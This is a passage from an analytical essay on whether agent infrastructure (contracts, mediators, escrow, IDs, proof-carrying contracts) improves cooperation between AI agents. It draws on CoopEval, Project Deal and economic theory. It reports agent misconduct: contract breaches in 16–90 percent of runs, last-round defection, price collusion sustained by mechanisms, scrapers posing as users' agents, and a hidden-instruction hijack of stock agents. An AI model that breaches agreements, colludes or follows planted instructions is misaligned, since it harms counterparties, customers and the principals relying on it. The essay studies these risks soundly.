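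The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before moving. In one version, a separate model turned the agreement into a short piece of structured data, both agents approved it, and software carried out the transfers. This raised the pair's total reward from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum.

On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both agents finished 46 percent of the time with contracts in ordinary language, compared with 61 percent without a contract and 79 percent with structured contracts. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 1.3 squares per agent, so the agents still had to trade for the rest. They traded less under the ordinary-language contracts and often cited the contract as their reason for refusing. Apparently, a contract that covers part of a task can make agents neglect the rest.

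The gains were also uneven. On boards where only one agent needed help, structured contracts raised the weaker agent's reward by 68 percent but did not significantly change the stronger agent's. The stronger agent's principal would have little reason to pay for such a contract. Wyse and colleagues tested each of six models only against copies of itself, and ran most of them once per board.

### What the figures can bear

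CoopEval's software recorded every action correctly, collected every payment and followed every mediator's rule. A contract could demand any whole number of points, and no agent could run out of money or refuse to pay. All the agents knew exactly what each outcome was worth to everyone. Two firms swapping datasets would have none of these advantages. The score of 0.80 is therefore best read as what contracts can do once enforcement, measurement and identity are solved. Contracts did worse than communication alone in Ng and Shen's market.

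CoopEval also lacks two useful controls. Contracts and mediation gave agents two extra stages in which to think about cooperation, but no version let them propose and vote on a non-binding plan. There was also no version that changed only a contract's payment and kept its wording. The agents' written reasoning is some evidence that the incentives mattered, since the most common reasons they gave for their choices were their own payoff and the likely equilibrium.

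Small details of presentation can also affect cooperation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve open-weight models through several classic games and found that swapping the order of two actions reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Only 8 of 71 comparisons of such changes showed a clear effect. Wording is unlikely to explain an effect as large as the one from contracts, which appeared in all four games, but it could explain the gap between the two reputation records.

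Developers have since released stronger models than any tested in CoopEval. These models may write better contracts, but they may also be better at slipping in terms that a partner misreads. They may also behave differently when they know which round is the last. In the 20-round games that de Melo and colleagues ran, some reasoning models cooperated to the end, while others systematically defected in the last round. CoopEval's agents can't plan a last-round defection because they don't know when the game will end, but many commercial deals have a known end date. CoopEval's code is public, so anyone can rerun the games with current models and a known last round.

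## What outside mechanisms cannot supply

Agents that trade for real principals will usually lack the complete information and perfect records that CoopEval's agents had. Better escrow services and fairer judges would only partly make up for this lack.

### Private values

Suppose a seller's agent and a buyer's agent bargain over a dataset. The seller's agent knows the lowest price its principal would accept, and the buyer's agent knows the highest price its principal would pay, but neither knows the other's figure. They ought to trade whenever the buyer's figure is higher. But each agent can get a better price by misstating how much its principal values the data, with the buyer's agent understating it and the seller's agent overstating it. Sometimes both misstate it by so much that a worthwhile deal falls through.

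Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can rule this out. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller whose values are independent and can fall anywhere within two overlapping ranges. No procedure then has all four of these properties:

- The good changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
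- Each party does best by reporting its value honestly, if the other does too.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
- No outsider adds money.

The theorem covers haggling and bluffing too, despite its honesty requirement. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a broker could ask both parties for their values in confidence, play their equilibrium strategies for them, and carry out the result. Neither party would gain by lying to the broker, because a profitable lie would have been a profitable change of strategy in the original game. So if no honest procedure is fully efficient, no other procedure is either.

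Now let each value be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gap *d* between the buyer's value and the seller's has density 1 − *d* when it is positive, so the possible gains from trade average

∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6.

One rule does remove the incentive to lie. When the buyer reports the higher value, the buyer pays the seller's figure and the seller receives the buyer's, so neither party's report affects its own price. But the organiser must cover the gap on every trade, and its expected loss is 1/6, equal to the expected gains from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no fully efficient procedure can work with a smaller subsidy.

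Without a subsidy, the best procedure trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Its average gain is 9/64, about 84 percent of what is possible. It misses 44 percent of the worthwhile trades, but those are the ones with the least to gain.

A simple game achieves this. Both agents name a price at the same moment, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for ⅔*s* + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* offers ⅔*b* + 1/12. On a scale from $0 to $100, a seller who would accept $50 asks for $58.33, and a buyer who would pay $70 offers $55. They don't trade, so they miss out on a joint gain of $20. An escrow service wouldn't have saved the deal, because the theorem already assumes that both sides carry out the procedure's outcome.

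The size of the loss depends on how likely each possible buyer and seller value is. Liu, Qin and colleagues proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) that when the two values are independent, the best feasible procedure captures at least half of the possible gains, and in the worst cases hardly more. Earlier results had placed the worst-case figure between 32 and 74 percent. The theorem that some loss is unavoidable does not cover every situation. For example, if the seller's value is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 that either may refuse produces every worthwhile trade.

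### What verified disclosure could change

The traders in the theorem can only state their values, and their statements may be false. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) show in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that if agents can instead prove their private information and disclose it conditionally, any efficient outcome can be an equilibrium, provided each party does at least as well as it would if the other set out to punish it.

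Being able to prove one's strength may not be enough to prevent conflict. In one example, a country offers to divide a territory with another whose army may be weak or strong. If the army is strong, the second country could prove it and avoid a war by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point. The first country could then launch a sneak attack there, which it wouldn't risk without knowing where to strike. So the strong country refuses the inspection, and the two may fight. It needs a way to disclose information only to a rival that has already bound itself not to exploit it.

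It is also hard to prove what a dataset is worth to someone. A shopping agent could show the seller its signed AP2 mandate, which proves the spending limit its principal set. But a principal who expects the seller to see the limit has reason to set a lower one, so the principal bluffs instead of the agent.

Disclosure should work better when the other side can judge the value by inspecting the goods. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) models an inventor who needs an investor but risks losing the idea by describing it. Both send agents into secure hardware, which releases the idea only if they reach a deal. Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 to the inventor alone. Without the hardware, the inventor says nothing and keeps 40. With it, the agents split the extra 60 evenly, and the inventor gets 70. However, the companies that run the hardware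 have more reason to break in as the idea becomes more valuable, so the hardware protects ideas only up to some value. Dividing the secret among several providers raises that limit.

### Conduct that nobody can prove

A contract can be enforced only on the basis of facts that some source can confirm. Software can confirm that a file arrived by Tuesday, but not that the seller's agent checked the figures carefully.

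Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, list several causes: people can't foresee everything, writing and enforcing extra terms costs money, and courts can't verify some terms at a reasonable cost. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

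AI agents could make some contracts more complete. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that they might serve as commitment devices by carrying out actions that depend on potentially complex conditions. An agent could also add a clause covering hurricanes, for example, at almost no cost. But lower drafting costs don't make a party's effort observable.

AI services have this problem too. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) points out that a client can't tell whether a bad answer came from bad luck or from a provider that secretly used a cheaper model. The client could penalise all bad answers. Suppose the better model fails on 10 percent of jobs, the cheaper one fails on 30 percent, and using the cheaper one saves the provider 1 unit per job. If the provider forfeits *d* units after each failure, cheating costs it an extra 0.2*d* per job on average, so *d* must be at least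 5 to remove the gain from cheating. An honest provider then loses an average of 0.5 units per job through bad luck and will presumably raise its price to match. If the cheaper model fails on only 15 percent of jobs, *d* must be at least 20, and an honest provider loses an average of 2 units per job, twice what it would save by using the cheaper model.

A stronger incentive for the measurable part of a job can also lower the value of the whole job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs where only some parts can be measured. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, a contract that pays for data by the row encourages the supplier to add useless rows.

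Repeated dealing covers some conduct that contracts can't, because a buyer that recognises careless work but can't prove it to a judge can still take its business elsewhere. This requires accurate monitoring and patient traders, as Schlegel and Sun note. Ownership can also help. Economic theory suggests giving an asset to the party whose unprovable decisions most affect its value. For instance, a data supplier that receives a share of the revenue from its data has a reason to check the figures even when nobody is watching.

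Outside institutions can also fill gaps in a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a contract that pays a worker for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, because courts, employers and ordinary manners discourage breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. The example supports building institutions around agents, but an agent must also be able to work out what those institutions would expect of it.

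*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) offers the most ambitious reply. It proposes running an agent inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which controls everything the agent can do to the outside world. The Airlock performs an action only if the agent first supplies a correct mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract.

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights in hotels and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels that score at least 7 out of 10. No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so both sides appoint an "expert" when they sign, such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating.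 The expert then gives the hotel a 5, and gives the same score when asked again. The Airlock releases a €300 fee once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa.

This greatly extends what can be enforced, and the guarantee holds even for a malicious agent, as long as the Airlock and its descriptions of the tools are sound. But quality is enforceable only because the expert's verdict counts as the truth. An agency that knows the model and the prompt could find out which photographs earn a 7, and the family would have no grounds for complaint under the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms.

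### Skill in using the mechanism

Someone has to write the right agreement. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated catering business. Two agents negotiated a supply contract in ordinary language, then carried it out over several weeks of payments and production. Prices could change, stock could spoil and deliveries could go missing.

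The agents reached good contracts when little could go wrong, but in one highly uncertain setting only three of nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. The agents left out clauses for bad luck unless the researchers prompted them to include some. Nothing enforced the contracts, and agents broke them in 16 to 90 percent of runs, even when they could easily have complied. Direct instructions or institutional incentives in the prompt cut the breach rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, though the agents also earned significantly less. Incentives improved compliance much as premise 2 predicts, but a fine for breaking a contract can't add clauses the contract lacks, such as one covering spoiled stock.

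Agents must also recognise when a mechanism protects them. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to answer an investor's questions about an invention. They told some agents that secure hardware hosted the conversation and would delete it if no deal followed, and they gave some of these agents the result of a security check. Another model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 to 1.

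| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The conversation is not secure | 0.30 |
| The conversation is secure | 0.45 |
| It is secure, and a check confirms this | 0.47 |
| It is secure, but the check fails | 0.09 |

Every model sensibly revealed less after a failed check. The effect of a successful check varied between models, although it should have encouraged disclosure. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o revealed 71 percent less than it had without a check. The agents may have had other reasons to hold back, and none of the conversations took place in secure hardware. Still, an inventor's agent gains nothing from a secure environment if it doesn't disclose the invention there.

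In both studies, some of the missing skill could come from outside the model. The principal's software could run the security check itself and then tell the agent to disclose. In the uncertain catering market, the language models did worse than a simple negotiating program that starts with an ambitious target and lowers it as the deadline approaches. Such a program is useful only with a counterparty, so it counts as infrastructure. Reviewed contract templates would help in the same way.

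Somebody still has to choose the template and tell the program what the principal values. Strict enforcement can even demand more skill. Under a proof-carrying contract, an agent that can't find a proof can't act, although a separate proving tool may help it. CoopEval's two weakest models often failed to use even well-designed mediators.

A mechanism can lower the skill that cooperation requires and let one competent drafter serve many agents, but an agent below some level of skill gets little from it. Infrastructure therefore cannot fully replace skill, and Premise 4 holds only in its narrower form, for models already above that level. The level seems to be higher for long, uncertain deals than for the prisoner's dilemma.

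### Cooperation towards the wrong ends

Suppose the two datasets in the swap contain customers' medical records. An escrow service confirms that both files are genuine, and both firms gain. The mechanism has worked as intended, but the swap harms the customers, who were never party to the deal. Chan and colleagues warn that better cooperation between agents may come at the expense of those outside the group, including people less able to use the technology.

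Binding commitments may also hurt the principals. An agent that misunderstands its principal could commit money to a project the principal doesn't support. Normally the principal would cancel, but a commitment that the principal can cancel is worth little to the other side. A one-day cooling-off period would catch some mistakes, but it would also leave every partner unsure for a day whether the commitment will hold. For large sums, requiring the principal's approval before the agent commits is probably better.

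Chan and colleagues propose *oversight layers* for this purpose, which monitor an agent and let a person or a trusted program step in before it acts. But people tend to ignore warnings that come too often, and a principal who approves of the medical records swap won't stop it. Protecting outsiders requires rules that the parties can't waive, such as privacy law, or a platform that refuses certain trades. Somebody must also have the power to stop agents that don't respond to payoffs at all, like the worst offender in the simulated town.

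The same tools can serve better purposes. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents running AI companies could promise not to build systems above a certain capability level without adequate safeguards, if their competitors promised the same. A commitment registry would enforce a price-fixing agreement just as well as it would enforce that promise.

### Adoption

Many of these mechanisms are useful only if others have them too. If 10 percent of agents can use a commitment registry and agents meet at random, both agents can use it in only 1 percent of meetings. At 50 percent adoption, the figure is still only 25 percent. Early users therefore benefit little, and a well-connected company can win with an inferior product. Chan and colleagues add that a dominant company may prefer incompatible systems. An agent's reputation could be stuck on one platform, just as a restaurant can't move its Yelp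 profile to Google.

A few mechanisms are useful without wide adoption. Oversight layers, such as rollbacks, help a company handle its own malfunctioning agents even if no other company uses them. Two firms that trade regularly can set up an escrow account or a payment contract between themselves. But the mechanisms that make it safer to deal with strangers (reputation records, agent IDs and shared lists of unpaid judgments) need many participants.

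A widely used standard is hard to replace. Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another where to send traffic, but any provider can claim a route it doesn't have. In 2008, a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that providers have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version, because much of the benefit comes only after many others have switched.

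### What companies will build anyway

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan expects private companies to provide most agent infrastructure. Customers want agents they can control, so developers have reason to offer spending limits, previews and undo functions. Customers also want agents that can deal with others, so companies have reason to build communication protocols, reputation systems and ways to make credible commitments. MCP, A2A and AP2 fit this prediction, since companies created them without being told to.

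Companies' interests may differ from their customers' in the details. A developer could set the default spending limit too high or hide the undo function for certain purchases. Chan thinks companies have the weakest incentive to deal with risks that spread across the whole system. For example, if several businesses use the same agent to manage their stock, an attacker could hijack every copy with one hidden instruction on a supplier's website. Few customers choose an agent because it makes such an attack less likely. Possible protections include pooling anonymised data on agents' behaviour across companies, and circuit breakers that suspend agents' activity in an emergency. In finance, US regulators standardised circuit breakers only after the 1987 crash.

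Chan sees only one thing that governments clearly need to provide, which is a way for agents' counterparties to check official IDs. Otherwise he wants governments to monitor whether private infrastructure is secure, treats all agents fairly and works with competing systems, and to go further only if it fails. Governments may lack the technical skill to build it themselves, and users may fear surveillance if they do. This approach seems reasonable for payments and messaging but less convincing for dispute resolution, where a biased forum can be profitable and its victims may never discover the bias.

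Chan's forecast strengthens the earlier doubt about premise 5, which was that an extra researcher may change little. If a payment protocol would appear in March without the researcher's help and in February with it, the researcher has added only one month of its benefits. But if no company would ever build a shared record of agents' broken promises, a researcher who builds one can take credit for nearly all of its value.

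Work on something that companies would build anyway can still matter if it changes what they build, not just when. Standards are hard to replace, so a security check or a way to transfer reputations could last for decades if someone adds it early. The opportunity to do so may be brief. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that separate channels for agents' traffic will be harder to promote once agents can use ordinary websites well.

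The table matches each cause of failure with the mechanisms that address it.

| Cause of failure | Mechanism that addresses it |
|---|---|
| An agent can't make a binding promise | Escrow, payment contracts, mediators, commitment registries |
| An agent doesn't know whom it is dealing with | Identity binding, agent IDs, certificates, reputation records |
| A victim has no remedy | Dispute resolution, rollbacks, compensation |
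| Agents use incompatible systems | Shared communication and payment protocols |
| Each side hides what a deal is worth to it | None in general; secure inspection if the goods reveal their value |
| One side can see poor conduct but can't prove it | Repeated dealing, reputation records, an expert both sides appoint |
| Nobody can see how much effort an agent made | None directly; penalties for bad results, at a cost to honest agents |
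| An agent can't write or judge an agreement | Templates and negotiating programs, in part |
| An agent misreads what its principal wants | Oversight layers and spending limits, in part |
| A deal harms outsiders | None that depends only on the parties' consent |
| An agent doesn't respond to penalties | Blocking the action in advance, if software can recognise it |
| Too few others have adopted a mechanism | None; it takes common standards, large early users or public support |

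## Whether infrastructure makes capable agents more powerful

Infrastructure can let an agent do more without changing its model, so premise 5 depends on who gains power this way and how much. Stronger agents may take most of the gains, and groups may do things that single agents can't. Coalitions may profit at the expense of outsiders, and useful agents may attract money for training better models.

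### Do stronger agents gain more?

Tewolde and colleagues report each model's CoopEval score on the same scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last row, calculated here from their unrounded figures, gives the best model's lead over GPT-4o, the weakest model overall.

| Model | None | Repetition | Reputation, simple record | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
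| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| **Best model's lead over GPT-4o** | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

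Contracts and mediators, the two mechanisms that produced the most cooperation, also more than doubled the gap between stronger and weaker agents. But repetition roughly halved the gap, and under reputation the small Qwen model did better than any other, so mechanisms don't always favour stronger agents.

Every mechanism raised GPT-4o's score. Without one, it scored below zero because it cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the other models consistently defected. Contracts raised its score by 0.58, compared with about 1.0 for Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. Repetition helped GPT-4o more than Gemini, raising their scores by 0.63 and 0.52 respectively.

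Both versions of Gemini scored above 1 under contracts, more than they would have scored if every agent had cooperated. No outcome in these games gives the players a higher total than universal cooperation, so the excess must have come from other agents' payoffs. The simulation in which higher-scoring models spread through the population supports this. Once those models had taken over, the score of Gemini without reasoning fell from 1.14 to 1.00, presumably because few of its remaining partners used contracts badly.

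However, the gap comes only partly from strong agents exploiting weak ones. Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating to the mediator was its dominant choice, but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". A principal could fix that with a line of code that always delegates to an approved mediator. The ranking also doesn't follow capability neatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second under mediation but fell behind the much cheaper Qwen under contracts, where Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes "overly nice".

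GPT-4o is also an old model, so using it as the baseline makes the gaps look large. With Qwen as the baseline, the best model's lead is 0.05 with no mechanism, 0.29 under mediation and 0.36 under contracts. The pattern is the same but the gaps are smaller, and the last figure is rough because Qwen's results under contracts varied so much between games.

Even when everyone gains, it matters that some gain more if they compete for scarce goods, though not if the goods can be produced in any quantity. In the lopsided registry deal, A gets 2.4 units and B gets 1.2, when each would have had 1 without the registry. B is 0.2 units better off, but if both principals then bid everything they have for the same apartment, A wins, whereas without the registry they would have tied.

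### Two markets of Claude agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured how much a better model helps people trade real belongings. Sixty-nine employees each received a budget of $100 and told Claude, in an interview of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled on Slack, an office messaging service, without human intervention. In the run whose deals were carried out, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

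In those mixed runs, people with Opus closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Over all four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. If the two effects add up, as in the statistical model, an item costs $5.13 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus, a difference of about a quarter of the mean price of $20.05. The true effect may be smaller, because agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have found better opportunities.

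The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. This weakens the case that competition will close the gap, since customers won't replace an agent they think is doing well.

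Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change its sales or prices. Anthropic notes that this is in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

Project Deal shows a gap between models, but it doesn't show whether infrastructure widens that gap. The market had almost no infrastructure, and every run used the same arrangement. Agents had no set negotiation protocol, and the main safeguard was that Anthropic settled all payments itself by adjusting participants' gift cards. Testing the effect of infrastructure would require running the mixed market twice, once with open haggling and once with, for example, standard contracts.

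A more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), asked employees in six offices to bring a book to give away. After a five-minute chat with each person, agents ranked pairs of books the same way as their principal 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their principals, not because they traded badly. Longer interviews might therefore have helped the participants as a whole more than better negotiators would have.

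Infrastructure could still widen the gap between strong and weak agents by increasing the number of deals they make. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automated bargaining lets firms negotiate with suppliers that weren't worth a human negotiator's time, so both gains and systematic errors multiply across transactions. An advantage of $2.45 per purchase adds up to $24,500 over ten thousand purchases. Escrow and agent IDs are meant to let agents make many deals with strangers, so they would increase a strong agent's total lead even if its advantage per deal stayed the same.

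### Groups that can do more together

As Törnberg recounts, OpenAI's evaluation agents achieved more together through a shared channel in 2026 than they were likely to have achieved alone.

Some commercial evidence suggests that better coordination has the same effect. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, in which older and newer versions of its agent swarms built the database program SQLite from scratch. Better coordination delivered similar quality at a fraction of the cost. The company was writing about its own product. All the agents also worked towards one goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents whose principals disagree.

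How much a group gains from adding agents seems to depend on how different the agents are. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) cites research in which adding agents improved performance on complex tasks, with larger gains on harder ones. But the gains may shrink sharply when the agents are very alike, because their outputs overlap more as the group grows. Agents with different models, tools and roles can do better than a larger group of similar ones. If so, infrastructure that connects agents from many companies could add more collective capability than a single company gets by running more copies of its own agent.

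A more capable group of agents does not necessarily behave better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) reports that organisations of AI agents improved their business scores but fell behind on ethics in 12 consulting and software tasks. The tasks were simulated, so the results are only weak evidence about deployed agents.

Different kinds of infrastructure help different groups. Communication protocols are useful to any group, including one that plans a break-in. Escrow and dispute resolution are mainly useful to parties that don't trust each other. A criminal who runs a hundred copies of one model has little need for a court to settle disputes between them, so withholding escrow from honest traders would do almost nothing to stop the criminal's plan. But the criminal would want payment tools and respectable IDs to rent computers or hire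 outsiders, and an ID check at that point could stop the plan.

### Collusion on price

Jackson and Wilkie's two firms used payment promises to sustain a monopoly price. CoopEval includes a game with a similar temptation to undercut, the traveler's dilemma, in which full cooperation means both sellers name the top price of 5. The cheaper seller's bonus equals the other seller's penalty, so their average payoff equals the lower price. Converting the scores back from a 0-to-1 scale gives an average lower price of about 2.2 with no mechanism, 4.0 with a mediator and 4.1 with a contract. If real shops behaved the same way, customers would pay nearly twice as much with either mechanism as with none.

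This shows that the mechanisms can sustain high prices, but not that agents would knowingly fix them. The models saw abstract payoffs with no mention of customers, and a model that recognised a cartel might refuse to join. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents that disregard everyone else may amount to collusion.

Agents may not need any infrastructure to collude. Sharp and colleagues cite research on pricing algorithms that learned to collude tacitly, keeping prices above the competitive level. A contract would make collusion more stable, but it would also create evidence that tacit collusion doesn't leave. A platform can penalise a seller for charging too little only if the contract specifies a minimum price, and a competition authority with access to the registry could read that term. Authorities would lose this evidence if sellers could keep their contracts secret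 from everyone, so privacy protections for ordinary trades should probably let authorities inspect contracts with good cause.

Better data on how models behave in use would also help. Hadfield and colleagues describe a proposal for AI companies to publish this data regularly, perhaps every quarter, in *model deployment cards*. The cards could include how agents coordinate and how often they attempt to collude. Companies already have most of this information, though they may be reluctant to publish anything embarrassing.

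### People without agents

Outsiders can also lose without any cartel. Suppose 100 landlords advertise apartments, and 80 of them move to a marketplace that accepts only agents with IDs, because deposits and references are easier to check there. Someone without an agent can now choose from 20 apartments instead of 100, even though everyone in the new marketplace agreed to their own deals and no landlord meant to exclude anyone.

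Sharp and colleagues raise a similar concern about public services. If governments design services around agents, people without one may be at a disadvantage, while wealthier people use premium agents to get better results from healthcare or the courts. Access to a model isn't enough to prevent this, because running an agent also takes software, connections to other systems and some expertise. Cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions control many of those connections, so their rules can affect who benefits. Some people will also decline to use an agent on principle.

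Agents could also help people who are now at a disadvantage. Sharp and colleagues suggest that publicly provided agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for the people who struggle most with paperwork. Consumer agents could compare prices and flag deceptive offers, which would reduce the advantage companies already have over their customers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could weaken the power online platforms have over their users, if the platforms let them in. It proposes that people should ordinarily be entitled to use a service through an agent they have authorised. The agent would have to disclose whom it acts for and why, and a platform could restrict it only if it caused harm or could reasonably be expected to.

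Such a right helps people who have agents but not anyone else. People without agents would need a rule that essential services must keep offering a good alternative to using one, much as some shops have to accept cash. None of these sources measures how many people agent infrastructure has excluded or helped so far, so the balance between the two is still a matter of judgment.

### Faster development of capable models

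The last worry is that infrastructure indirectly leads to more capable models. It makes agents more useful, which brings in customers and investment, and developers spend part of the money on training. The infrastructure also produces data and test environments that help with that training.

There is evidence for the first link. Hadfield and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 42 percent of consumers said they would let AI do all their shopping in at least one product category. Of the people Anthropic asked after Project Deal, 46 percent said they would pay for a similar service. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend on their quality, and firms to compete to design, deploy and make money from them. But none of this shows how much infrastructure adds to demand, or how much of the revenue would go into training.

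CoopEval suggests that the incentive to upgrade an agent depends on the mechanism. A principal who replaced GPT-4o with the best model would gain 0.28 with no mechanism, 0.69 under contracts and 0.15 under repetition. Gode and Sunder's auction also suggests that rules can reduce the benefit of upgrading, since random traders with a budget rule captured almost as much of the possible gain as business students did. When the rules produce most of the gain, a principal has less reason to pay for a more capable agent. Infrastructure could therefore raise or lower the demand for capability, depending on how much it rewards skill.

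Infrastructure could also plausibly make agents more capable by supplying training data. Each trade leaves a record of what the agent had to do and what it did, and a dispute adds a judge's verdict on the result. A developer could use these records to train its next model. Sharp and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, in which dominant firms use their data to build better agents, attract more users and so collect more data. Developers could also train models on the games that researchers use to study cooperation mechanisms, since Tewolde and colleagues offer CoopEval partly as a set of benchmarks for agent developers.

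A related concern is that companies collecting training data will pose as users' agents to gain access to websites. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* cites data from Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, showing that training-data scrapers produced as much as 32 times the traffic of users' agents in 2025. The paper argues that an agent sent to book a flight exceeds its authority if it also collects data for its developer, and that identity checks let websites block scrapers that hide who they are. These checks would catch an undeclared scraper more easily than a properly identified agent that secretly keeps a copy of what it reads.

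The idea that infrastructure speeds up model development is therefore mostly conjecture. People want agents that can trade for them, and trading produces useful data, but none of the work cited here measures the effect on the pace of development. A court or a reputation registry probably has little effect, because developers already have strong commercial reasons to train better agents. Communication and payment protocols may have a larger effect, but companies are building those anyway.

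### Compared with training models to cooperate

Each of these problems can also arise from training. A developer that trains a better negotiator can charge more for it, and models trained to work together can cooperate to do harm.

The main difference between a trained skill and infrastructure is that the skill goes wherever the model goes. A model that has learned to read its partner's intentions can use that skill to commit fraud on a computer that nobody monitors. An agent that can hire strangers only because it has a certificate and an escrow account loses that ability when somebody revokes the certificate and freezes the account. So power that comes from infrastructure is easier to take away, as long as the agent can't get the same services elsewhere.

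Training has an advantage over mechanisms in protecting outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues call their approach "morality-agnostic" because the mechanisms work even for agents that care only about their own payoffs. This makes them robust between the parties, but it doesn't protect anyone else. A model trained to refuse price-fixing would protect customers under any mechanism. Its restraint might not last, however, if it costs the model's users money. Tewolde and colleagues cite research in which agents that learn independently in one-shot social dilemmas tend to end up defecting.

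The two approaches can also make up for each other's weaknesses. An agent shut out of the banking system might turn to cryptocurrencies, where no bank checks its identity or reverses its payments. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers could fine-tune agents to refuse unregulated currencies unless a person has authorised them. Training such a narrow refusal is unlikely to make the model better at negotiating or deceiving.

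It has been argued, but not yet shown experimentally, that infrastructure spreads fewer dangerous skills than training does. A fair test would train one group of models to cooperate and give another group a mechanism, bring both to the same rate of cooperation, and then compare how well they deceive and manipulate partners in games without a mechanism. The second group should be no better at this than before, since its models haven't changed, so the test would mainly measure how much better the first group had become.

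### Designs that limit amplification

Giving everyone access to the same market doesn't remove the advantage of having a more capable agent. Everyone in Project Deal could use the same Slack channels, but people with Haiku still got worse prices. A free or subsidised agent of reasonable quality would help more. Sharp and colleagues think such an agent may be good enough for most basic uses where extra capability brings diminishing benefits. Bargaining may not be one of those uses, because the result depends on how an agent compares with its opponent.

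*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* also mentions the suggestion that credentials could match agents only with others of similar capability, like weight classes in boxing. An owner would then have reason to make a strong agent look weak to enter an easier class. Weak agents might also lose valuable partners. In CoopEval, for example, a poor drafter could benefit from a good drafter's contract, but not if it were matched only with other poor drafters.

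Simple standard contracts seem more promising because agents don't need the skill to draft them. Contracts may be too complicated for some models. They were the only mechanism in CoopEval that failed to solve the stag hunt for GPT-4o and Qwen. Researchers could rerun the games with one fair, prewritten contract instead of the agents' own proposals. If GPT-4o's deficit of 0.69 shrank considerably, drafting and choosing contracts would be its main cause.

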